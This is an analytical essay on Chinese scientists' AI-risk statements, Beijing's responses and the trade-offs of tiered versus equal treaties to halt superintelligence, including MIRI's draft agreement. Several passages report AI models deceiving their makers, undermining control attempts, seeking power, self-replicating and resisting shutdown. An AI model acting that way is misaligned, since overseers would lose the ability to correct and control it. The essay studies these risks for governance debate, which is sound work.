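| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi |
| IDAIS Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinate safety research and regulation between governments | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi |
| IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | Prohibit systems that cross set red lines | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhang Peng |
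| IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | Prepare jointly for emergencies; fund ways to verify safety claims | Yao, Zeng Yi |
| IDAIS Shanghai, July 2025 | Make developers prove safety; agree red lines that can be verified | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions are met | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhang Peng |
| IDAIS London, April 2026 | Stop the spread of tools for cyberattacks and biological misuse | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |

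The first of these, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no particular policy, which helps explain why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) counted three Chinese experts among more than 370 signatories. The third was Zhan Xianyuan, also of Tsinghua.

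The Oxford participants were more specific about who should act. In the Chinese text, published by Tsinghua University, they said that all governments, especially those of the leading AI countries, had a responsibility to prevent the worst outcomes and restrain reckless competition. They also wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, which would be awkward for China's open-weight developers.

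The Beijing statement comes closest of the five to a prohibition. It would forbid AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their makers, as well as systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. It is stricter than the superintelligence statement in one respect, because it could forbid a model far below superhuman ability. Its ban on systems that help with cyberattacks may already cover some public models.

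Zhang Peng also signed the Beijing statement, which makes Zhipu's plan for a self-training model doubly awkward for him. Whether the plan crosses the red line depends on how much control people keep over the training. If Zhipu's engineers approve each round, he can say that the model isn't improving itself autonomously. A treaty with the same wording would allow the same argument.

In Venice the scientists described AI safety as a "global public good" and proposed agreements for states to respond jointly to an AI emergency. In Shanghai they focused on deception, after experiments where models undermined their makers' attempts to control them. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises their requests. Developers would have to test and monitor advanced models before and after release, and an international body would coordinate standards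 and check that nobody crossed the red lines.

These requests would allow work on very capable AI to continue if it passes the tests. Overall, the IDAIS statements support red lines, testing and cooperation. The October 2025 statement goes further, since it would stop a whole line of research by default and put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to resume it.

The London meeting, held at the Royal Society on 17–19 April 2026, focused instead on misuse. Its statement warned that within a year non-state actors with little technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could, and that biological misuse would soon follow. It called on states to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on frontier models and get better at testing them, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London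 Declaration* (2026). The statement mentions loss of control only at the end, among future challenges.

This is non-proliferation, and it closely resembles what Scott Bessent said a month later that he wanted from Beijing. The scientists may have influenced the two governments, or both groups may have been reacting to the same models. Six months after signing a call to prohibit superintelligence, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin put their names to a much more practical programme that the United States and China could pursue without limiting their own laboratories. This doesn't show that they had changed their minds, because participants in a dialogue where Chinese and Western scientists must agree on a text will tend to choose tasks that governments might take up.

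### Routes to policymakers

Several of the scientists have access to officials, which makes their views matter more. The most visible institution is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), founded in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its leaders include Yao, Zeng and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who also chairs a government-established expert committee on AI governance. In the main study of the association, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) describe it as a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks. So far it has mainly represented China in international discussions, whereas the British institute has its own staff to test frontier models.

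CnAISDA therefore gives people who worry about superintelligence a recognised role but little power, since it can't stop a company from training a model. Its position is also slightly ambiguous, because foreigners treat it as a government body while its members can speak as academics. This suits Beijing, which can learn from the association's foreign contacts without being bound by what its members say abroad.

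Some signatories have advisory or government ties. Zeng served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, and in July 2023 he told the Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. Two experts from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, signed the Shanghai statement. Their signatures are the closest to official ones on any of these texts, though both signed as individuals.

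Some of the scientists have also met officials. After the Beijing dialogue in 2024, participants presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and IDAIS reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". They held similar meetings after the Shanghai dialogue in 2025. The organisers do not name the officials or describe anything they promised to do, and the enthusiasm may have been only politeness towards prominent visitors.

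It is hard to tell how much influence all this has had. A Carnegie Endowment study (2024) found that concern about catastrophic risk had been spreading through China's AI community over the previous two years, well before the superintelligence statement. The standards committee TC260 now lists several of the dangers that the scientists described in Shanghai, including deception and resistance to shutdown, but it cites industry reports and could have reached the same conclusions without the scientists. Chinese officials have adopted measures closer to the testing and monitoring that IDAIS requested than to the prohibition proposed in October 2025.

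### The response in China

No Chinese ministry is known to have commented on the October 2025 statement, although the Foreign Ministry often comments on foreign proposals about AI. This silence is poor evidence of either support or opposition, because governments ignore most open letters and this one contained no request addressed to Beijing by name.

State media gave the proposed ban at least some coverage. In February 2026 a People's Daily commentator interviewed Zeng Yi about superintelligence, and China Daily published excerpts in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026). The editor's note cited the open letter as the occasion. It described the proposed ban as temporary, put the word "prohibition" in quotation marks and said that some scientists supported it. It added that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's.

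Zeng argued in the interview that safety must come first and that current methods of teaching human values to AI would probably fail with a superintelligence. He said the world needed an effective international institution and that it was better to "slow down a bit" than to risk an irreversible disaster. He recommended the government's *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which contains no ban on superintelligence, as a basis for cooperation, and did not ask China to support the ban.

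Zeng said that countries with advanced AI have a greater responsibility to prevent the reckless development of superintelligence. China has long made the same argument about nuclear disarmament, saying that the strongest powers should do the most. But China is one of the strongest powers in AI, and Zeng did not exempt it from this responsibility.

Alarming language about AI has since become quite common in the official press. In September 2026 the Global Times reported that three researchers at the American company Anthropic feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade, and the state-run site Guangming Online carried the story. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) includes an English translation of the story. On 16 November the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, went further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at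 odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. *Qiushi* did not call for slowing down, and some readers took the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

Independent and commercial media also discuss these ideas fairly freely. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined more than 60 mainland Chinese pieces about four Western essays on advanced AI and found that they summarised the dangers urgently and accurately, but often left out competition with the United States and control by the Communist Party. Chinese writers can apparently say that AI might kill everyone, but have to be more careful about assigning blame.

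There is also strong opposition. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, the computer scientist Gao Wen rejected calls from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to slow frontier AI. "Development is paramount," he said (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gao directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, so he is at least as close to policy as Yao or Zeng. Tsinghua, where Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin work, co-hosted the forum. Xinhua's report on the event, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026), quoted speakers on cooperation, trust and clear legal rules but did not mention Gao's remarks or the dispute.

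Gao would, however, restrict systems that can go beyond the parameters set in their design or change their own goals, the Russian news site SIA reported. A superintelligence that nobody could control would belong to that class. Gao may therefore be closer to the signatories than the headlines suggested, at least on the most extreme systems. But if a developer promised that its superintelligence would stay within its design, Gao's rule would let the work continue, whereas the October 2025 statement would stop it until scientists and the public were satisfied.

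### Sixteen associations and the language of fairness

On 14 April 2026, a much larger part of China's scientific establishment published its own position. *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework* (Jiang, 2026) reports that sixteen associations, including the China Computer Federation and the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, issued a joint initiative on global AI governance. The China Association for Science and Technology, the Party-led umbrella body for such groups, released it that day.

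The associations call safety a "bottom-line requirement", insist on human control, and name loss of control, self-replication and autonomous escape as possible systemic risks. Two of these three risks would breach the red lines the scientists drew in Beijing in 2024.

But the initiative combines these warnings with the government's position on equality. The associations say all countries have an equal right to take part in AI research and governance and to choose policies that suit their national conditions. They oppose "technological hegemony", academic barriers and unreasonable monopolies, and they want developing countries to have more access to data and training and a larger say in the rules. They support an AI body under the United Nations but do not propose to prohibit anything.

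Three days after the initiative came out, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were in London for the fifth IDAIS meeting. Within a week, senior Chinese scientists had put their names or their organisations behind two quite different documents. The London statement, meant for a joint Chinese and Western audience, concerned attackers who threaten every country, while the initiative, which came from Chinese bodies alone, added complaints about hegemony. The two are compatible, but a negotiator who had read only the London statement would be badly prepared for talks with Beijing.

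The associations' text is a better guide than individual signatures to what the state wants scientists to say. Organisations under Party leadership don't usually publish foreign-policy positions that the Party dislikes, while an individual can sign a foreign letter with much less coordination. The text also suggests that Chinese advocates of an equal ban would probably present it as a defence of human control that gave no country an advantage, and would ask for wider access to ordinary AI in the same document.

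### A hopeful memo and its critics

MIRI, which has drafted its own treaty to halt superintelligence, cites Chinese scientists alongside Xi and his diplomats in its memo on promising signals from China. The memo quotes Yao's June 2025 warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and Zeng's comparison of humans facing superintelligence to ants facing humans. It also quotes Zeng and Xue Lan from a Capitol Hill discussion that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted at the end of April 2026. Zeng said there that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough, which is almost exactly the situation the October 2025 statement was written for.

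The memo's quotations are real, and its main claim, that China has long been willing to engage on global AI governance, is modest. But it lists statements by individual experts alongside statements by the government. At the Security Council meeting in July 2023, for example, Zeng warned of extinction as an invited expert, while Zhang Jun, who spoke for China, warned of AI becoming a runaway horse. A reader could easily attribute Zeng's stronger warning to the government.

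The memo also quotes selectively in MIRI's favour. It includes the 2023 initiative's passages on preventing risks and creating an international body, but not those on equal rights and technological barriers, which are at least as prominent. Oddly, it also omits the superintelligence statement, the only text in which these scientists ask for roughly what MIRI wants. The memo is meant to persuade American policymakers that talks are worth trying, so it doesn't need to be balanced, but it is much less useful for predicting which treaty China would sign.

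Sceptics emphasise that little of this concern has become policy. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as a "powerful but governable technology". Asia Times described the signatories of the superintelligence statement as mostly Western and contrasted their fears with a Chinese view of AI as a tool that good governance can direct to the common benefit. Officials who see AI as governable will probably want better controls and consider a prohibition unnecessary.

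This contrast is too simple, though. In *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, logogram points out that many Chinese researchers follow the same online debates as their American colleagues and have much the same anxieties about a technology that could transform the world. Thibodeau draws a more useful distinction: his impression is that Chinese AI companies increasingly believe in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people, but have not yet taken superintelligence seriously. If he is right, they might not fight a ban on superintelligence very hard at first, but they would resist once they saw that the ban could affect the self-improving models they were already planning.

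### Approval, tolerance or private conviction

There is little evidence that the signatures show state approval. Beijing could have signalled support for a prohibition on many occasions, including Xi's speech in Shanghai and the summits with Trump. CnAISDA is not known to have endorsed the statement as an organisation, and the associations' initiative, which came out six months after the statement, did not include a ban. Xi's letter to Yao shows that the leadership honours him, but Xi wrote it more than a year before Yao signed, and it was about Yao's career as a teacher and scientist.

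The evidence for official tolerance is much stronger. Party committees supervise appointments at Chinese universities, and academics usually need permission to travel abroad for work. The authorities therefore had several ways to show displeasure, and there is no sign that they used them. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin travelled to London the following April and signed again. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) publicised the meeting. In May, an article by the university's institute for AI governance, Tsinghua University (2026), reported on Zeng's and Xue's appearance in Washington under their official titles.

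Officials may have tolerated the letter because they thought it harmless, or even convenient, since the companies best known for pursuing superintelligence in 2025 were American and a campaign against them did not hurt China. Their tolerance would face a harder test if a Chinese scientist called on the government to stop a particular project at a Chinese laboratory, which none of the signatories is known to have done.

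Private conviction best explains the scientists' records. Zeng signed a call in March 2023 to pause training of the most powerful models for six months, well before such warnings were common in China, and has repeated his concerns since. Yao has helped lead five international dialogues on the subject and has warned of "existential risks" both at home and abroad. They would be unlikely to put in this much effort for a view they did not hold. The case is weaker for Zhang Peng because his company's plans conflict with a prohibition. Still, a chief executive can want a rule for everyone while refusing to stop alone, and many people at American laboratories say this is their position.

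The signatories' conviction and the government's tolerance of it still matter for an equal ban. If the leadership ever considered one, it would find respected Chinese scientists who had already made the case and knew their foreign counterparts. A tiered treaty has no such group behind it, because none of these statements calls for allowing some states what others are forbidden. But the leadership can also turn to Gao Wen, and so far its policy has been much closer to his advice.

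## Tiered and equal AI treaty drafts measured against China's stated terms

The statement that Chinese scientists signed in October 2025 calls for a ban in one sentence. Western researchers have written much longer designs, with thresholds, inspectors and voting rules, which make it easier to see where Beijing would object. A plan by Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University to ration advanced chips is the closest to an NPT for AI. The draft agreement that MIRI published in November 2025 is the fullest equal ban. No government has adopted either.

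### A tiered design: chips for certified countries

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an International AI Agency to set safety and security standards for the largest training runs, and a Secure Chips Agreement to enforce them. The countries that make the most advanced AI chips would promise not to export large quantities of them to any country the agency had not found compliant. The NPT restricts exports of fissionable material in much the same way.

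If Saudi Arabia wanted 100,000 of the newest chips, it would first have to regulate its own AI developers, accept the agency's monitoring and enter the chips in an international registry. The chips might also contain hardware that reveals their location by how long they take to answer a coded signal. If Saudi Arabia later broke the rules, suppliers would stop selling to it, and its existing chips would be out of date within a few years.

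Unlike the NPT, which fixed its upper tier by a cutoff date, Belfield's proposal would let a country enter the upper tier by changing its conduct. The same rule would formally apply to every importer, but Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, because of hostility between the two powers, Beijing's objections to chip controls and Western fears of espionage. China would therefore start in the lower tier and could leave only with its rivals' approval. Belfield also wants the United States and its allies to train the most advanced systems in a joint project, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the project's last phase.

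Belfield concedes that critics could call the plan hierarchical and hostile to China, but replies that American controls already cut China off from advanced chips and the agreement would give it a way to regain access. That argument was stronger in 2024, when Belfield wrote the paper, because Washington has since opened a narrow legal route for some chips without asking Beijing to accept an agency's oversight of its laboratories.

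A better-known proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), would put China on the permitted side. It would apply non-proliferation only to "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. Governments would track advanced chips, protect the trained parameters of the best models from theft, and encourage companies to block malicious users. The great powers would restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI, with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres.

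China would not need certification from anyone under this strategy, which would include China's ability to sabotage an American project as part of the system. Beijing might still object to the category of pariah states. Iran would be an obvious candidate for that category, so China could have to deny advanced AI to a member of its own organisation, WAICO.

### MIRI's ban and its council of two

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set limits far below superintelligence, because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They measure training by the number of computing operations it takes:

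- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a new model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs permission and may use only approved techniques.
- Below 10²², anyone may train freely.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.

The draft's upper limit would have forbidden DeepSeek's V3 model, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The draft also cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations at the end of 2026 would achieve as much as 9 × 10²⁴ did two years earlier. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods.

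Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster at that limit would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so small undeclared clusters would be little use for forbidden training. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

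These prohibitions are the same for every country. The power to run the system is not, because the draft reserves much of it for the United States and China:

| Matter | The United States and China | Every other party |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | Its only initial members, each with a veto | Can join if both agree |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | An inspector from each must approve every run | Must satisfy both inspectors |
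| Information from monitoring | Receive all of it, unfiltered | Receive what the technical staff share |
| Search of a suspected site | Either can block it | Can request one, but cannot veto it |
| Amendments | Take effect when the two agree | Can only recommend them |

The agreement's technical staff can allow exceptions to the upper limit for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, but either Council member can veto them. To train a very large medical model, Brazil would need an exception that neither the United States nor China vetoed. The United States and China would also need each other's consent for their own exceptions, but only they could bargain as equals.

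Scher and colleagues defend this as reflecting who leads in AI, and say the Council can grow. The two countries would also fund the system through contributions to its budget. Still, by China's stated terms, the ban meets the demand for the same rules but not for equal control, because developing countries would have hardly any say and it would operate through a coalition outside the UN. China would hold a higher rank than it does in the Security Council, where it shares the veto with four other states. If China's position explains its conduct, Beijing should find this part of the draft attractive.

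### One line drawn in three places

Where a treaty draws its line matters as much to China as whether the rule is equal. On the index Raschka uses, the best American model scored 368 at the start of December 2026 and the best Chinese model scored 337. Suppose a treaty used this index to draw its line, and no other country had a model above 330. No real treaty could rely on such scores alone, since a developer learns them only after training, but they help illustrate the choice of where to draw the line.

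| Rule | Who may go further | China's stated terms | What China gains | What China loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only countries already above 350 may pass it | The United States | Ranks systems by risk; breaks equal rights, equal rules and the ban on exclusion | Some protection from reckless developers elsewhere; perhaps chips in return | Any lawful way to catch up |
| Only countries already above 330 may pass it | The United States and China | Protects China's own right to develop; breaks equal rules and the ban on exclusion for everyone else | Legal parity with Washington and no new rivals | Credibility in the Global South; open release of its best models |
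| Nobody may pass 400 | Nobody | Meets equal rules, non-exclusion and control by risk; the right to develop is in dispute | An end to the race above 400, and room to close the gap below it | The chance to overtake above the cap; some secrecy |

Negotiators could address China's other demands under any of the three rules, by bringing the rule to the UN or adding promises to share technology.

The common cap is the best of the three for China on paper, but much depends on its level. With a cap of 400, Chinese companies would have 63 points of room left and American companies 32, so China could catch up while American companies waited at the cap. With a cap of 300, both would have to stop training better models but could presumably keep those they already had, so the American lead would become permanent even though the rule was the same for both.

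The line at 330 is also less safe for China than it looks, because China's best model is only seven points above it. Officials who wanted the line to follow the frontier would keep raising it. If they raised it to 340 before China's next release, China would fall into the lower tier.

### Where the containment argument depends on China's tier

A Chinese official who called a tiered treaty containment would be making an argument of this kind:

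1. Advanced AI is becoming a main source of economic and military power.
2. The treaty stops some countries at a certain level and lets others continue.
3. China is one of the countries that must stop.
4. The United States will therefore pull further ahead, and China will have no lawful way to catch up.
5. American officials want this result, or at least knew that their line would produce it.
6. The treaty is therefore a means of holding China back.

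Few people in this debate dispute that AI brings power. Official statements about keeping a lead, and the treaty designs themselves, also provide plenty of evidence about American intentions. Belfield writes that tighter chip controls would initially aim to maintain the allies' leverage over advanced hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues want the Western world to stay at the forefront. A treaty could hold China back even if its drafters cared only about safety, and that effect alone would give Beijing reason to refuse it.

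The argument that the treaty contains China depends on the claim that China must stop. That claim is true if the line is set at 350, and the rest of the argument follows fairly easily. If the line is set at 330, China does not have to stop and can no longer call the treaty containment of itself. India could make the same argument, with China among the countries containing it. Because the objection disappears when China moves up a tier, it is an objection to China's place in the tiers, though Chinese diplomats could still oppose the treaty on behalf of other countries.

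Beijing could still complain about access to chips and models if a treaty moved China to the upper tier, because a legal right to train larger models is worth little without the chips. It could adapt the complaint to an equal ban by saying that the ban froze an existing American advantage. Negotiators could address either complaint without changing who was allowed to build what.

### Two cases against the nuclear template

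Some Chinese scholars reject the nuclear model whatever position it would give China. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (roughly, "Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argue that people who compare AI with nuclear technology notice that both are disruptive but overlook how differently they work, and mistakenly treat US-China competition as a repeat of the Cold War.

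Su and Jia think AI is more like solar power than nuclear power, because it improves through open sharing and is valuable only when it spreads into many uses. They argue that nuclear-style secrecy would slow innovation and widen the "intelligence divide" between countries with advanced AI and those without it. Nuclear regulators know what to look for but not where it is, whereas nobody can say in advance what AI's dangers will be or where they will appear. Su and Jia call this "common ignorance" and conclude that a single central authority is poorly suited to governing AI.

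Their second objection is political. Washington and Moscow dominated nuclear governance, and Su and Jia warn that the nuclear analogy would remind countries of the limits the NPT put on latecomers. Governments that expected similar limits on AI would hurry to develop it before the rules were settled, which would worsen the arms race the rules were meant to prevent. Su and Jia cite the American Diffusion Rule as an attempt at a technological blockade, and DeepSeek's success as a sign that blockades fail.

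In their conclusion, Su and Jia call on governments, companies and researchers to turn existing national experiments into a global regulatory system by consensus, with rules that adapt as the technology changes. They also advise experts to separate near-term from long-term risks, and to stop focusing on superintelligence and doomsday while neglecting more immediate problems. They would probably also be lukewarm about a ban that applied equally to every country.

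In one passage, Su and Jia say that regulators should control the components through which AI spreads, not its finished forms and uses. That is close to Washington's argument for controlling chips, which they condemn elsewhere. They could answer that the American system controls components for one bloc's benefit, but then they would be objecting to who holds the controls.

The American scholars Horowitz and Kahn (2025) reach a similar verdict in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, mainly on practical grounds. They argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that it has no essential ingredient suppliers can withhold as they withhold enriched uranium, and that its value rises gradually, whereas even one crude bomb changes a country's position at once. They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control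 something nobody else can get. They prefer bodies that set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

Horowitz and Kahn agree with Su and Jia that AI is general and hard to contain. But Horowitz and Kahn do not object to a country using export controls to gain time, and they mention extending a technological lead as one use for that time. Su and Jia consider the division into blocs itself harmful. Belfield thinks chips might be easy to control, since many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, while each sensitive nuclear item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. If so, Horowitz and Kahn's practical objection would be much weaker, but Su and Jia would have more reason to worry, because an effective blockade excludes people more thoroughly than a leaky one. Solving the technical problems of a tiered treaty would therefore not win over Chinese critics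 like Su and Jia.

Horowitz and Kahn also allow that superintelligence might warrant special treatment. They accept that it could give its first owner a lasting advantage, as the atomic bomb did, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven.

### What an equal ban would offer Beijing

The simplest attraction for China is that the United States, as the leader, would have to stop. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their agreement.

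*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to question the common assumption that a halt must be against a state's interests. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why the answer may differ for Beijing and Washington. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to either country, losing it −100, and a halt by both 0. The United States has a 70 per cent chance of winning and China 30 per cent. There is also a 10 per cent chance that the race ends with nobody in control of the AI, which is worth −*C* to each.

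- If China races, it can expect 0.9 × (30 − 70) − 0.1*C*, or −36 − 0.1*C*.
- If the United States races, it can expect 0.9 × (70 − 30) − 0.1*C*, or 36 − 0.1*C*.

China does better with a halt even if it completely dismisses the danger of losing control of AI. The United States prefers a halt only if it puts the cost of losing control above 360. On these numbers, Beijing could support a ban without sharing the scientists' fears, and Washington would be harder to persuade.

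But the calculation assumes that both sides stop. If China secretly continued alone and was sure to win, it could expect 90 − 0.1*C*, which beats the halt unless *C* is above 900. Unless it truly feared losing control, a government that signed because it was behind would therefore be tempted to cheat if it thought it could get away with it.

Inspection could also favour China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes an imagined crisis in which an American company, working with its government, develops AI that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips, and Beijing threatens war if development continues. The two countries then agree to let China check that American progress is slow, and most of the monitoring takes place in the United States, where most of the chips are. China might also receive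 the previous generation of models or a share of the economic gains. In this scenario China is the inspector, a situation that its usual complaints about intrusive inspection don't address.

### What Beijing would have to give up

The right to develop would be a more serious obstacle to MIRI's draft treaty than the treaty's name suggests. Even if Chinese officials accepted that this right never covered superintelligence, they would find it much harder to say the same of a model like DeepSeek-V3, which exceeded the draft's limit in 2024. The draft also restricts some research, and nobody may fund, publish or teach the subjects it bans outright. Scher and colleagues want a wide safety margin because nobody knows where the danger begins. They encourage work on particular uses such as drug discovery, and they describe their numbers as guesses that negotiators could change. A higher limit would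 suit China's economic plans better but leave less room for error.

Equal limits would also preserve an unequal starting position. In practice the draft sets a cut-off date, much as the NPT does, because companies could go on running models they trained before it took effect. Anthropic could keep Claude Fable 5.2, but Moonshot could not train a model to match it if that took more than 10²⁴ operations. Chinese companies would also have no right to use Anthropic's model, because the draft lets the owner decide who gets access.

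The same applies to chips. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend on how capable a country's AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. If two countries had equally good models and one had four times as many chips, it could run about four times as many copies at once. A ban on better models would leave that difference in place.

MIRI's draft would make it hard for China to narrow the US lead. It restricts research into making AI chips and designing better ones, areas where China is trying to catch up. Sales of chip-making machines between members would need the agreement of the whole Council, so the United States could veto a sale to China. Sales of finished chips would have a presumption of approval, but the United States would not have to permit them. A Chinese negotiator would probably ask for a guaranteed supply of chips, access to the best existing models,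 or the retirement of models above an agreed level. Without at least one of these, the ban would not be fully equal.

#### Open-weight models

A ban would conflict with open-weight releases in two ways. First, models already released would remain in use. MIRI's draft does not forbid a company to publish the parameters of a permitted model, and it acknowledges that nobody can recall parameters already published. Moonshot's existing models would stay on computers around the world, and other companies could adapt them with up to 10²³ operations of further training. Second, Moonshot could not train larger successors. Users abroad choose Chinese models partly because good new ones keep appearing for free, so China would slowly lose that advantage.

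The releases would also weaken the ban. If someone published a model that could do much of the work of AI research, controls on training would no longer be enough, and inspectors would have to monitor how people used the copies. Scher and colleagues warn that controlling use would be much more invasive than controlling training. Each stronger release before a treaty makes it more likely that use would have to be controlled. If the limit on training came early enough, an equal ban, unlike a tiered treaty, would let China keep all its open releases.

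#### Inspectors

Chinese developers would have to disclose their code and data for every training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, then have an American inspector approve the run in person. Chinese inspectors would have the same power in California. Because China trails in AI, it might learn more from the exchange than it gave away, which American companies would also notice. But China would also reveal any smuggled chips and the weaknesses of its domestic ones.

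China's past conduct suggests that it would prefer visits to declared sites over surprise searches, and the draft's terms suit that preference. A search on suspicion needs the consent of both Council members, so Beijing could block one on its own territory. Inspectors could have less physical access to military sites and use more automated monitoring there.

Other clauses remove some of this protection. Members would promise not to hide forbidden work from each other's satellites and intelligence services, and to offer asylum to people who report violations. A country with credible evidence of a forbidden project could, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb it, and other members would agree not to treat a measured attack as aggression. China could veto a search and then be attacked by a government that took the veto as proof of a violation. Beijing would find this very hard to reconcile with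 its usual position on sovereignty and the use of force.

### Would China sign in order to cheat?

American critics Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China strongly favors AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They expect that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this to Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. They add that a general slowdown would help China because it is behind. Instead of a treaty, they want the United States to deny China and its allies as much technology as it can.

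Their worry is reasonable. The calculation above shows why a country that mainly feared losing the race could be tempted to cheat, and independent courts do make it harder for a government to break its own rules quietly. But they exaggerate China's enthusiasm. They cite the 2025 action plan and the proposal for WAICO, neither of which would cap anyone's AI. A government that hoped to trap its rival in a one-sided ban could have proposed one, and China has not. Their historical cases are also German and Soviet, and the Chinese conduct they describe concerns trade, industrial policy and espionage, not a broken arms treaty.

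Dodge and Hochberg also call meaningful verification "almost impossible", because the same model can draft a legal brief and then an attack, with no visible change. (They disclose that an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote the section containing this argument.) Their point is a good objection to a treaty on how people use AI, but MIRI's draft mainly restricts training, which needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Scher and colleagues believe intelligence agencies could find data centres with about 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. A secret project that needed few chips might therefore escape detection.

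Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on controlling chips. They report that Chinese buyers have obtained restricted chips with false paperwork and rented others through cloud services. Such evasion would weaken a treaty, but it also weakens export controls. Under a treaty, inspectors could at least look for the chips inside China.

A treaty could also fail in China even if the leadership wanted to keep it. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, would stop development of the most powerful models for 20 years. It relies on national regulators independent enough of politicians to close projects and dissolve companies. China has no such regulators. Its AI agencies answer to the Party and often enforce rules in campaigns that follow political priorities, so they might hesitate to stop a laboratory that senior officials regarded as a national success.

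Local governments would be another problem, because their officials are promoted for delivering growth and may protect a company that brings jobs and prestige. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, authorities in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. An AI laboratory protected in this way might train several models just below a legal limit and merge them into a stronger one, while its own review board approved the paperwork.

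Beijing dealt with the false pollution figures by sending central inspectors who bypassed the local authorities. It could do the same with data centres if it cared enough about the treaty. China's civil nuclear industry is an even closer precedent, because IAEA inspectors work there alongside Chinese agencies that are part of a Party-led state. Competent regulators and outside checks may be a realistic substitute for regulatory independence. MIRI's draft relies more on outside checks than *A Narrow Path* does, since foreign inspectors would approve the larger training runs themselves. Someone would still have to find any clusters that local officials had hidden.

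Beijing's interest in the treaty could also fade. The threat of losing foreign chips gives China a reason to comply while it needs them, but less so as its own factories improve. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses two inducements that might replace that threat, giving members a share of the technology and restricting trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Sharing technology matches what China already asks of advanced countries, but the trade restrictions would make China, as a member, help run the kind of exclusive market it condemns.

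The United States already has the chips and could leave a treaty more easily, so Beijing would want protection against an American withdrawal too. MIRI's draft would require a departing country to give a year's notice and, before it leaves, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. These terms are far stricter than the NPT's, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept them.
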